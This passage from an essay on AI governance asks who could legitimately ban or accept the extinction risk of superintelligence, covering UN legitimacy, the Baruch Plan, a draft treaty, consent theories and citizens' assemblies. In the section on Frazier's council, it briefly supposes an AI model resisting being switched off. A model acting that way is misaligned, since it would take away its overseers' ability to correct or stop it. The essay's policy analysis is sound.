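Buchanan and Keohane ask instead for the continuing consent of democratic countries. The institution must also not persist in violating basic human rights, must provide benefits that people could not get without it, and must not stray too far from its own rules and stated aims. Outsiders need enough information to judge whether it meets these standards, and some way of getting it to change. They treat these standards as matters of degree, so an institution that meets them only partly has a weaker claim to legitimacy, but not necessarily none.

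Judged by the benefits of a ban, the Security Council has a strong claim to forbid superintelligence, because only the Council can bind every country. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and the danger could come from a country that stayed out.

The Security Council's record on rights is mixed. In the 2000s it kept lists of suspected supporters of terrorism whose money governments had to freeze, and people on the lists could not see the evidence against them. For that reason, the European Court of Justice struck down the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a listed Saudi businessman, in 2008. The Council later appointed an ombudsperson to review such cases. Its record of following its own rules is worse. Russia was presiding over the Council when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the next day it vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion.

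By the same test, the Council's claim to authorise the risk is much weaker. Developers already build without the UN's permission, so granting it would give people nothing they could not get otherwise, except perhaps an end to a race. Buchanan and Keohane also rely heavily on outsiders being able to criticise an institution and correct its mistakes. People could still campaign against a wrongful ban, but nobody would be left to correct the mistake if the Council authorised the risk and humanity died out.

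The Russian draft shows how badly a government can represent its people. Its other sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea, and none of the five governments holds power through a free election. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates political systems, estimated that 72 percent of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024. That figure includes India, which many people call a democracy, but it would still be more than half without India. If the UN voted to accept a risk of extinction, a large share of the votes would come from governments that their citizens had never been able to choose.

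Democratic governments have a better claim, but their consent is not their people's consent either. An ambassador at the UN votes on instructions from a foreign ministry, usually without a vote in parliament and often without the public knowing. A treaty is somewhat better in this respect, because many countries can't ratify one until their legislature approves it.

Poor representation is less of a problem for a ban, because a government needs much less of a mandate to keep people out of danger than to accept danger on their behalf. A mayor who stole an election can still close a bridge that is about to collapse, and most residents would be glad of it, but he can't sign a form accepting the danger of driving across for them. Closing the bridge still inconveniences residents, and they would be right to object if he kept it closed for years on a false pretext. A ban on superintelligence could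 deprive some people of a cure, so it too needs evidence and a way to end it.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried to create an international body with the power to forbid a dangerous technology. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy. That June, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan to the commission. Under the plan, a new international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. Punishment for breaking the rules would be certain, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had, but only after the system of control was working.

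Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards. The veto would stay. Under Baruch's plan, the Americans would still have had bombs while inspectors visited Soviet mines, and America's friends would have had most of the votes on violations. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to disarm before anybody could check what Soviet laboratories were doing.

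On 30 December the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report that followed the American plan. The plan needed the Security Council's approval to take effect, and the Soviet Union still had the veto there that Baruch wanted to remove. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Baruch's authority could have forbidden a country's reactor and also built reactors of its own. Its designers hoped that building reactors would keep its staff expert enough to spot cheating. But it would also have given the staff a reason to judge the authority's reactors favourably, a conflict of interest much like the one that later troubled the American Atomic Energy Commission.

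### The draft treaty of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, proposes a treaty governed by an Executive Council. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and countries with enough power or influence over AI might join later. All other countries could sign the treaty and would have to obey its rules, but most would have no seat on the council.

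The draft would prohibit training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the Sanders and Casar bill. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods.

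The research ban is needed because the number of operations required to reach a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100), so a developer could then use 10²² operations to reach an ability that now takes 10²⁴. Without the ban, the Executive Council would have to keep lowering the limits. This trend is also the best argument for keeping the council small, since a rule that needed 193 governments to agree to every change would soon be out of date.

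With only two members, neither founder could outvote the other, so each would in effect have a veto. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto for violators, and the Soviet Union refused to join. The draft avoids that failure by giving the two strongest countries control, but a council they control could reliably refuse other countries and would be unlikely to punish either founder. The draft would also have the United States give up its technological lead, which the draft acknowledges is a drawback. Baruch never asked his own government to do that before the controls were working.

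A treaty between the United States and China would not be enough by itself. The draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. It therefore proposes export controls and sanctions against countries that stay out, followed if necessary by other means of disrupting their work. If those means included bombing a data centre, international law would require either a valid claim of self-defence or the Security Council's authorisation. A Security Council resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could complement the draft by extending the treaty's rules to every country without the use of force.

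The draft would lift the ban once building superintelligence was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions include a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, wide agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build the system. The draft leaves the details open. It quotes a 2025 public statement that called for a prohibition until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", but its own conditions do not include public agreement. The governments running the treaty could therefore decide, on expert advice, that the remaining risk was acceptable for everyone.

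### Imposing a ban and lifting it

The UN has a much stronger claim to forbid the risk than to accept it. Governments gave the Security Council the power to deal with threats to the peace, and a ban would use that power as intended. Later governments could correct a mistaken ban, and unelected governments can help protect their people even though they could never consent to the risk on their behalf. The UN's claim to forbid the risk is weakest where the Council would have to use force to enforce the ban, since a war between nuclear powers could kill hundreds of millions of people. The claim also depends on the danger being real, which is a good reason for the scientific panel, rather than the Council's members, to publish the evidence.

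Lifting the ban would again raise the question of who may accept the risk. Suppose the Council banned superintelligence in 2027, and in 2045 the panel reported that careful research had reduced the risk of extinction to 1 percent. The Council would have the legal power to lift its ban. But if a developer then went ahead, eight billion people would face an expected toll of 80 million deaths, and 15 governments, some of them unelected, would have accepted that risk for them. The Council's legal power to ban the project would not give it anyone's permission to let the project proceed.

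## If universal consent is impossible, what follows?

If no company, government or UN body may accept the risk for everyone, the people exposed to it might accept it for themselves, as a patient can consent to surgery without a parliament's permission. If every living person agreed to a risk of extinction, nobody alive could complain that someone else had decided for them, though people not yet born would still have had no say. The usual reply is that nobody could ever get everyone's agreement.

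### Why nobody can get everyone's consent

Medical consent must be informed and voluntary, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the person must have the capacity to decide. The impossibility objection is that no project affecting all of humanity could meet these conditions for eight billion people, so requiring them would stop every such project.

Reaching everyone is the smallest obstacle to universal consent. Interviewing each person for an hour would take 4 million interviewers one year, if each worked 2,000 hours. India used about 2.7 million workers for its 2011 census, so governments could do this worldwide if they wanted to.

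Explaining the risk is harder. A surgeon can tell a patient how many people died in the last thousand operations, but nobody has such a record for superintelligence, and informed people's forecasts of the risk run from about 2 percent to 70 percent. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong similarly asks how people could give valid consent to deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change when the scientists themselves are deeply uncertain. But patients do agree to experimental treatments whose risks nobody knows, if the doctor tells them so. An interviewer could honestly say that the experts disagree and give the range.

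About 2.4 billion people are under 18, and tens of millions of adults have dementia. Parents can consent to a child's medical treatment, but mainly when it is in the child's interest. Parents would disagree about whether risking a healthy child's life for future cures met that condition.

Some of the other 5.6 billion people would refuse. Even if each had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, about 5,600 would refuse, and one refusal is enough to prevent universal consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that informed consent already lets one patient with no medical training overrule many doctors. This is workable in hospitals because a patient who turns down an operation mostly affects herself, but a person who vetoed a cure for cancer would be deciding for every cancer patient in the world.

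Sven Ove Hansson, the philosopher on whom Häggström draws, wrote in 2006 that large projects become impossible if everyone has a veto, but that without one the procedure isn't informed consent. He also argued that planners usually can't say exactly whose consent they need. That is a problem for a motorway, but a risk of extinction affects everyone alive, so it is clear whose consent is needed. His most important criticism was that informed consent invites people to accept or refuse a finished proposal, when they should also help work out the alternatives.

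A universal veto seems most absurd when the risks are small. Drivers slightly endanger pedestrians, and requiring consent for all such risks would bring ordinary life to a halt. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's version of the problem, in which he asks how low the probability of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, tries to solve the problem by considering the rights of people who create risks as well as those of people exposed to them.

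Wherever the line falls, a 5 percent chance of killing someone is far above it. A rule could give each person a veto only over actions by others that carried more than a 1 percent chance of killing her. People could still drive, fly, vaccinate their children and build power stations. The rule would stop governments from sending conscripts into dangerous battles but would block hardly any engineering projects. So the problem of paralysis is a good argument against a veto over every risk and a weak one against a veto over a large risk of extinction. The cancer patients' complaint remains, because one stranger's refusal could still deny them a cure.

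### Two opposite conclusions

Some people conclude that if nobody can get everyone's consent, consent is irrelevant and developers may go ahead. Others conclude that nobody may take the risk. Both conclusions need a further premise.

Some duties lapse when they cannot be met. A lifeguard with a broken leg, for example, has no duty to swim out to a drowning man. Those who call consent irrelevant assume that the requirement to get consent lapses in the same way, but a developer can always obey the rule "don't endanger people without their permission" by not building the dangerous system.

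Doctors face a similar problem when a patient arrives unconscious. She can't consent, but they may still operate if she would otherwise die before she wakes. They may not perform cosmetic surgery or test a new drug on her, and they should postpone whatever can wait until she can answer. Her inability to consent therefore permits them only to rescue her. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery fits a person who is already dying much better than a healthy ten-year-old, for whom the operation can wait.

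Unanimous consent is a plausible requirement only when refusing a risk leaves people in a tolerable position. If an asteroid were certain to kill everyone next year, and only an untested superintelligence with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone could deflect it, hardly anybody would insist that every person consent before it was used. People who conclude that nobody may take the risk from advanced AI are therefore too strict in assuming that only individual consent could ever justify it.

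In the debate on geoengineering, some critics call it undemocratic to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere because nobody could opt out of the effects. Wong calls this an "unwarranted leap", since people can consent without saying yes. One way is implied consent, which planners infer from the risks people already accept in similar situations. AI developers can't rely on this, because people have never accepted a technology with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Wong adds that whoever judged which risks were similar would in effect be deciding for everybody else.

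The two conclusions also rest on different defaults for cases where nobody has the authority to decide. On one view, people may do whatever no one with authority has forbidden. On the other, they may not put others in serious danger until someone with authority has allowed it.

When there is nobody to ask for permission, the default depends on what the action would do to other people. In a block of flats with no landlord or residents' association, a resident can repaint her kitchen, since that is nobody else's business. But the lack of anyone to ask doesn't permit her to knock down a wall that holds up the flats above. A 5 percent risk of extinction is much more like removing the wall. An emergency can change the default. If the building is on fire and the wall blocks the only way out, she may knock it down.

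Häggström calls geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy to advanced AI in this literature, because it could affect virtually everyone on the planet. He accepts that individual vetoes are unworkable but denies that companies may proceed without democratic consent. His position assumes that a collective decision can take the place of individual consent, and philosophers have proposed several other substitutes. A single case helps to compare them. Suppose a new system has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and if it works, its medicines give every person 20 more years of healthy life.

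### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, you and I each put up with the danger from the other's car, and in return we can both travel.

Developers don't offer such an exchange at present, because a farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable risk on them and has no guaranteed share in what they gain. If everyone gained 20 extra years of life, the proposal could allow the 5 percent risk, provided the farmer really would be better off. But equal rights to endanger each other aren't enough. If ten countries had an equal right to build one such system each, and all of them did, the chance that everyone died would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, assuming the risks were independent.

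The justification for taking the risk therefore depends mostly on the requirement that each person be better off, and somebody has to judge whether that requirement is met. The farmer might prefer 40 fairly safe years to a gamble on 60. If an expert committee judges that he is mistaken about his own advantage, he loses the power to decide for himself, which consent was meant to protect.

### What people would agree to under fair conditions

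One alternative is hypothetical consent, which is what people would agree to under fair conditions rather than what they actually agree to. In the best-known version, the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor in it. Similarly, one could ask whether people would accept the risk from AI if they didn't know whether they were old or young, sick or healthy.

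Imagined people who cared only about average length of life would accept a 5 percent risk, because a person with 40 years left would expect 0.95 × 60 = 57 years with the system. But people also care about what happens after they die. A reader objected to Bostrom's calculations that ordinary people want the world to go on and their children to be happy, which a sum of life-years leaves out. Imagined people with those wishes might refuse the risk whatever the medicines could do, so whether they accept it depends on the wishes we give them.

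The main objection is that hypothetical consent isn't consent. If a man takes your car and leaves a fair price on the doorstep, he has still taken it, even if you would have sold it to him. Wong considers the reply that hypothetical consent gets its authority from the fairness of the imagined conditions. He answers that fairness would then justify the decision by itself, and the imaginary agreement would add nothing. He also doubts that people with incompatible religions and ideas of a good life could agree on which conditions are fair, when the decision would change the conditions of human life.

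### What nobody could reasonably reject

Under contractualism, the moral theory T. M. Scanlon developed, an action is right if it can be justified to every individual. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains that a principle fails this test if any single person could reasonably reject it for personal reasons. Contractualists compare individual complaints rather than adding them up. They would save one woman from a terminal illness before sparing any number of people a mild headache, because no headache sufferer has a complaint as strong as hers.

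This seems to protect people well against a developer who trades lives for profits. But contractualists disagree about how to assess complaints about risk. The philosopher Johann Frick imagines a million children who will all die of a virus unless vaccinated. One vaccine would save every child but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying.

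Scanlon's original theory compared people's complaints according to how things would turn out. With the second vaccine, about 1,000 children would die, and their complaints would be stronger than any paralysed child's, so he would have to choose the vaccine that paralyses. Frick instead compares each child's prospects beforehand. If a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 out of 10, the second vaccine gives every child better prospects, worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. According to Rüger, Scanlon has since changed his position and credited Frick.

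On Frick's view, a developer could justify the 5 percent risk to each person, because 20 more years of life would improve everyone's prospects. A healthy child with 75 years left needs to gain only about four years to offset a 5 percent chance of immediate death, since 0.95 × 79 ≈ 75.

The view could also justify the risk when most people would lose by it. Suppose the medicines gave a healthy child only two more years. Her expected remaining life would fall by nearly two years, from 75 to 0.95 × 77, or about 73. A sick child who would live one year without the medicines and 70 with them would gain about 65 years on average. The sick child's complaint against not building the system would be about 35 times as strong as the healthy child's complaint against building it. Contractualists don't add complaints together, so the losses of billions of healthy people would not outweigh the sick child's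 complaint. A contractualist could avoid this result by giving a complaint against being put in danger far more weight than a complaint against not being rescued, about 35 times as much in this example.

Scanlon's original approach has a different problem with extinction. If a million children are vaccinated, at least one is practically certain to die, whereas the AI system has a 95 percent chance of killing nobody and a 5 percent chance of killing everybody. If a merely possible death is enough for a decisive complaint, nobody may build the system, but nobody may drive a car either. If the death must be practically certain, the extinction risk doesn't count at all.

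Rüger objects to Frick's view with a case about a villain who holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will either shoot at Zeta's box, which is ordinary glass, and kill her, or shoot at the other 25, which are heavy glass, and the debris will permanently disfigure the people inside, lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. When you can see Zeta, contractualists agree that you should save her. When the boxes are opaque and you can't tell who is in which, each hostage's expected well-being is slightly higher if the villain shoots at the ordinary glass box (about 9.6 against 9.5). Frick's view then requires you to let him kill whoever is inside. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make a difference, and he seems right.

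This objection matters more for the benefits than for extinction, because in an extinction everyone would be a victim and there would be no identity to hide. A developer that had never checked who would go without the medicines could tell each person that she would probably get them, while one that had checked would have to justify its plan to the people it knew it was leaving out. A standard for accepting risks shouldn't reward developers for not checking.

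Scharding (2020) adds that people differ in how much risk they are willing to run, so some could reasonably reject any risk limit based only on expected benefits. Scharding's solution is to also consider the population's average risk preference. But anyone more cautious than average would still face a larger risk than she would have chosen, which requiring consent was supposed to prevent.

### Permission with compensation

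In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considered letting people impose risks on others if they compensate anyone they harm. For example, a company could run a chemical plant near a village without asking each villager, as long as it paid for injuries. Endörfer defends compensation as a compromise, because banning highly beneficial activities often sacrifices too much to be justified.

The 5 percent extinction risk fails this standard for the same reason that Goodin's compensation for outsiders would not work here. Insurance could not compensate anyone after an extinction, and neither could a share of the profits, which would exist only if nothing had gone wrong.

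A developer could pay people in advance to bear the risk. At $5 million a life, the figure from studies of dangerous jobs, a 5 percent chance of death would cost $250,000 a person, or $2,000 trillion for eight billion people. That is more than 15 years of the world's economic output. The real price would probably be higher, because those studies measure small risks, and people want much more than 50 times as much money to accept a risk 50 times as large. Some people wouldn't accept the risk at any price. A developer that imposed it on them and paid them anyway would be forcing a sale.

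In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, the philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm proposes the stricter rule that it is wrong to risk more harm than people could realistically repair. This would forbid a 5 percent risk of extinction whatever the benefits. But nobody can repair a pedestrian's death either, so a strict version would also forbid driving. A workable version would have to tolerate very small probabilities of irreparable harm.

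Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity should compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. If a law stops a man with epilepsy from driving, the people it makes safer owe him something, such as the cost of taxis. By the same reasoning, the healthy majority that a ban on superintelligence protects would owe something to patients who lost the chance of a cure. An obvious first step would be to fund much more ordinary medical research.

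### Majorities and near-unanimity

The climate researchers David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer recommended informed consent for geoengineering research in 2009. Wong recounts that by 2013 they had abandoned it and argued that legitimate political institutions should decide, if those institutions represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. No existing institution represents everyone whom AI could kill, so under this standard nobody may yet take the 5 percent risk. If such an institution existed, its decision would depend on how its members voted.

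Majority rule is well justified when a group can do only one thing. If ten people in a lifeboat disagree about which way to steer, some of them won't get their way. Superintelligence presents the same problem, because humanity can't build it for those who want it and leave it unbuilt for the rest. But people usually accept majority rule within limits on what a majority may do to them. The passengers may not, for example, vote to throw someone overboard.

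A 5 percent risk of death lies between those two cases. This is a reason to require more than a bare majority, though a two-thirds rule would still let the project go ahead against the wishes of 2.7 billion people.

The most demanding version comes from Extinction Bounties, a website that proposes laws to deter catastrophic risks. It argues that people who want AI to replace humanity must first persuade far more than 99 percent of humankind, and it also demands democratic approval for any proposal that would jeopardise the species. The site holds that aligning a superintelligence is almost certainly impossible, so the risk it has in mind is close to certain death.

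If a plan would certainly kill everyone, even 99 percent approval is too little. The remaining 1 percent would be about 80 million people, and no vote could entitle the others to kill them. If a plan carried a 5 percent risk of killing everyone but offered cures for everyone, a 99 percent threshold may be too high, because it would let about 80 million people deny the medicines to everybody else. It makes more sense for the required majority to rise with the risk. Someone would still have to decide how large a majority each level of risk requires, and that choice would largely determine which plans were approved.

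A supermajority rule also favours whatever happens if the vote fails. If developers need 90 percent approval to build, just over a tenth of humanity can stop them, but if governments need 90 percent approval to forbid building, just over a tenth can keep it legal. Current rules favour developers, who need nobody's vote to train a more powerful model, while a minority of the US Senate can block most bills to restrain them. If people need permission to endanger others but not to refrain from doing so, developers should have to win approval before they build.

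Hansson's complaint about finished proposals applies to any such vote. Suppose building now carries a 5 percent risk, and 70 percent of people would prefer to wait until researchers had cut it to 1 percent but would accept 5 percent rather than never have the medicines. If the ballot offered only "build now" and "never build", they would vote to build now, and the developer could claim 70 percent support even though those voters wanted the risk reduced first.

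## Could the people of the world be asked directly?

Nobody has offered the world's people a vote on the risk from advanced AI. In October 2026 Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", while explaining how OpenAI's approach to strict guardrails differs from Anthropic's. Austin (2026) replied in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that most people would refuse that trade if they had any say. Several writers have worked out ways to ask the world's people directly, and companies and governments have tried parts of these plans on smaller questions.

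### Landemore's three tiers

Most of the plans rely on citizens' assemblies. A lottery picks people who together resemble a population, and they meet over a few weekends or sometimes months to hear experts, argue in small groups and vote on recommendations. In *What If We Fired All the Politicians?*, Landemore compares serving in one to jury duty, but says that assembly members enjoy it.

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (2023), the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and her co-authors Sorota and Tang called for a global assembly alongside local ones. Landemore still thinks that would be best, but she fears there may not be enough time. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), she proposed starting with a quick method and letting slower ones correct it.

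The quick method is to consult people through chatbots. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users, and their owners could ask them all the same questions in the same week. Landemore would ask what, if anything, people want the technology to do for them, what it should never do, and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months. The draft would include regional differences instead of averaging them away, since Europeans might care most about privacy while Indians and Kenyans might care more about development and controlling their own data.

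Next, people would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems only moderating. People could correct the draft or replace parts of it. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly convened by the UN. That assembly could ratify, amend or discard the earlier text. If time ran out before the assembly met, the world would at least have the draft.

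Landemore's questions don't cover how much risk of death people would accept. Nearly everyone, including the developers, would say that AI must never endanger humanity. To be useful, the consultation would have to present a trade-off, for example by asking whether people would wait ten years for a cancer cure if the delay cut the risk of extinction from 5 percent to 1 percent.

### An assembly as a witness between rivals

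An assembly might also help rivals who would slow down if they trusted each other. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, compare the AI race to Rousseau's stag hunt. A party of hunters can catch a stag, which will feed them for days, if they all hold their positions. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects someone else to.

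Suppose two countries each value a shared slowdown at 10 and racing at 6 whatever the other does, and get 0 if they slow down while the other races. A country should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that the other will too, because 10 × 0.6 = 6. Nobody has to force either country to slow down, but each needs a good reason to believe the other will.

Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness whom all the rivals find credible. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the verifying. But the labs engage those evaluators and write the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust the evaluators. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of labs and governments.

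An assembly of a thousand teachers, farmers and nurses would need inspectors to find out what is running inside a data centre in Texas. Its members could judge whether the inspectors had been honest, and they would not owe their jobs to the American or Chinese government. Their judgment would be valuable if they could speak freely, but a Chinese member who contradicted her government could be punished when she returned home.

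The argument also assumes that no government would rather race even if the others were willing to slow down. Suppose a government values winning the race alone at 12 if humanity survives and at 0 if it doesn't, and values a shared slowdown, which it believes would remove the danger, at 10. It would rather race if it thinks the risk of extinction, p, is below about 17 percent, because 12 × (1 − p) is then greater than 10. No witness could persuade such a government to slow down by reassuring it about the others, because it isn't afraid of being cheated. Trump's promise to encourage superintelligence sounds more like this preference than like that fear.

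### Giving a lottery body something to decide

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a smaller body with more leverage. A lottery would choose 100 Americans for two-year terms. After a three-month briefing, they would select three "constitutions", the documents that set out the values a developer trains its models to follow. Developers, research groups and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit candidates, and a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would check them for gaps and dangers. Developers could ignore the council's choices, but only models trained on one of the three constitutions could qualify for federal contracts.

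Few developers would willingly give up federal contracts, so this council would have leverage over them that Landemore's consultation lacks. However, it would decide how models should behave and have no say in whether anyone builds a more dangerous one. A constitution that forbade a model to resist being switched off would affect the risk of extinction only if training reliably made the model obey, which is the alignment problem. The council's members would also all be American.

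Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas went further, according to Democracy Without Borders, and suggested replacing or supplementing OpenAI's board with a citizens' assembly with members from all over the world. This resembles the board Altman described in 2016. Such an assembly might have real power over OpenAI, but other developers could keep building advanced AI.

### What companies have tried

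The companies have shown that they can consult large numbers of people cheaply. In 2023 Anthropic consulted roughly 1,000 Americans about Claude's principles, and they proposed more than 1,100 statements and cast some 38,000 votes on them. Anthropic trained a model on the results, and Landemore reports that in some areas its answers were less biased than those of a model trained on the company's own principles. In 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But a small internal team, with input from the model and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026.

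In 2023 OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and funded them to build ways of collecting public views on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. In 2022 Meta, working with Stanford, gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying and harassment in its virtual-reality world. It held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 people, on subjects such as how transparent chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data.

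The earlier objections to Anthropic's exercise apply to the other companies' too, since each company chose the subject and could ignore the answer. A commentary excerpted in The Living Library argues that these companies are interested in questions of design, not regulation.

### What public bodies have tried

The 2021 Global Assembly is the best evidence that a worldwide lottery is practical. A computer picked 100 places, favouring densely populated ones. Community organisations near those places recruited candidates, and a second lottery chose 100 members who together resembled humanity in features such as age and sex. They met online for about 11 weeks, with interpreters, to discuss how humanity could deal with the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. They presented their conclusions around the Glasgow climate summit, but the governments there had no duty to respond, and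 the assembly had no clear influence on the summit's agreement. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, March 2025) reported that a successor was being set up, again beginning with climate.

Taiwan's government got further with a narrower problem, scam adverts that used AI to impersonate people. In 2024 it texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about them. It then chose 447 people to resemble the population, and they deliberated online in groups of ten. According to Tang, the minister at the time, members had to convince the other nine people in their group before an idea could go forward. Tang also says that 85 percent agreed with the final package and the other 15 percent said they could live with it. Several parties in the legislature backed the package, and impersonation adverts fell by 94 percent within a year.

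Tang helped to run the assembly, so is not a neutral judge of it, and the new rules, rather than the deliberation itself, would have caused the fall. Still, the assembly led to rules that bound the advertising platforms. Its subject was also easy to agree on, since almost nobody is in favour of scams.

In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether to let Harvard build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which the mayor feared could cause a plague. City officials appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor, rather than choosing members by lottery. The council kept a moratorium on the riskier experiments while the board spent months hearing from scientists on both sides. The board recommended letting the research proceed with safeguards much like those the Asilomar scientists had proposed. Observer's *When the Future Came to City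 Hall* (2026) credits the clear rules with attracting the biotechnology companies that later filled the city. That may be too generous, since Harvard and MIT were already there, but the rules didn't drive the industry away.

In November 2026 some Americans also voted on ballot measures about data centres, which house the chips that train and run AI models. Such measures can decide whether a data centre is built and on what terms, and the voters are the people who would live with its noise and its demand for power and water. But refusing a data centre doesn't protect a town from extinction, because the developer can build in the next county, and a town that approves one for the tax revenue hasn't accepted that risk on anyone's behalf.

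None of these exercises put the question of extinction to people with the power to decide it. Cambridge came closest, because the residents thought they might be judging the risk of a deadly epidemic and the city could enforce its decision, though only within its borders.

### Who writes the question

In 2015 the British government planned to ask voters a yes-or-no question on whether the country should remain in the European Union. The Electoral Commission, an independent body, advised that this wording might favour "yes", and the government changed the answers to "remain" and "leave". A world vote on AI would need a similar body that neither the developers nor their critics controlled.

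The choice of options matters even more than the wording. A ballot could ask people what chance of extinction they would accept, at most, to let a developer go ahead in return for cures for most cancers. The options might be "none", "one in a million", "one in 10,000" and "one in 100". If the list went up to one in five, one in 100 would start to look moderate. Frazier's council has a related weakness, because its members could only choose among texts that others had written.

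An assembly could write the question. Its members might draft it to suit the answer they wanted, so a second lottery could choose different people to answer it, or it could go to a referendum. The organisers would have to test the question in many languages and on people who find small probabilities hard to compare, as most people do.

### Who counts as a voter

A world referendum would be the largest vote ever held. About 640 million people voted in India's 2024 election, which took six weeks, and the world has almost nine times that many adults. The United States has never held a national referendum, and its constitution contains no procedure for one. Ordinary voting rules would also exclude children, who have the most years to lose.

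Logistics are a smaller problem than unfree votes. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) reports that the world recently had 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, the first time in twenty years that autocracies were in the majority. Suppose governments that fake their results control a quarter of the votes and report 99 percent in favour of building. The proposal would then pass if about 34 percent of the remaining voters supported it, because

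(0.25 × 0.99) + (0.75 × 0.337) ≈ 0.50.

Leaving out countries without honest elections would punish their citizens for having bad governments, but counting the official results would let those governments vote in their citizens' place. A compromise might be to require a majority both in the total and among the countries where independent observers could watch the count. Faked votes could still block a project, but they could not get one approved. That seems better than the reverse, since people can end a mistaken delay but cannot undo extinction.

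Landemore's chatbot consultation would reach people whose governments might never ask them, but it has gaps. The big American chatbots aren't officially available in China, and about 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. People who use AI also probably view it more favorably than those who don't.

### A thousand people for eight billion

An assembly avoids the need to count billions of votes. If a lottery picks 1,000 people and a proportion p of humanity holds some view, the share of the sample holding it will fall within this distance of p about 95 times in 100:

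1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 1,000).

The margin of error is largest when opinion is evenly split, and for a sample of 1,000 people it is then about 3.1 percentage points. The size of the population hardly matters, so 1,000 people can represent the world about as accurately as they can represent France. The 100 members of the Global Assembly would have had a margin of error of about 10 points.

A 52 to 48 percent result in an assembly of 1,000 would therefore not show which side most of humanity was on. If the rule required support from two thirds of humanity, about 70 percent of the assembly would have to be in favor for anyone to be confident that the rule was met.

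The sample is much less informative about single countries. With eight billion people and 1,000 seats, there is one seat for every eight million people:

| Country | Population | Expected seats | Chance of having no member |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | about 183 | practically zero |
| United States | 345 million | about 43 | practically zero |
| New Zealand | 5.3 million | 0.7 | about 52% |
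| Vanuatu | 330,000 | 0.04 | about 96% |

Nearly half of the UN's members have fewer than eight million people, so each could expect less than one seat. Even the 43 Americans would be a poor guide to American opinion, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Reserving a seat for each country would ensure that every country was represented, but it would give someone from Tuvalu hundreds of times the chance of selection that someone from India had. When everyone faces the same risk of death, counting people seems fairer than counting countries. Small countries would have a better claim to reserved seats if the assembly were also dividing up the benefits.

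The 3-point margin assumes that everyone the lottery picks takes part, but many refuse. Organisers can balance the members by age, sex and education, but people who give up several weekends to discuss AI may also be more worried or more excited about it than those who refuse, and organisers can't easily correct for that.

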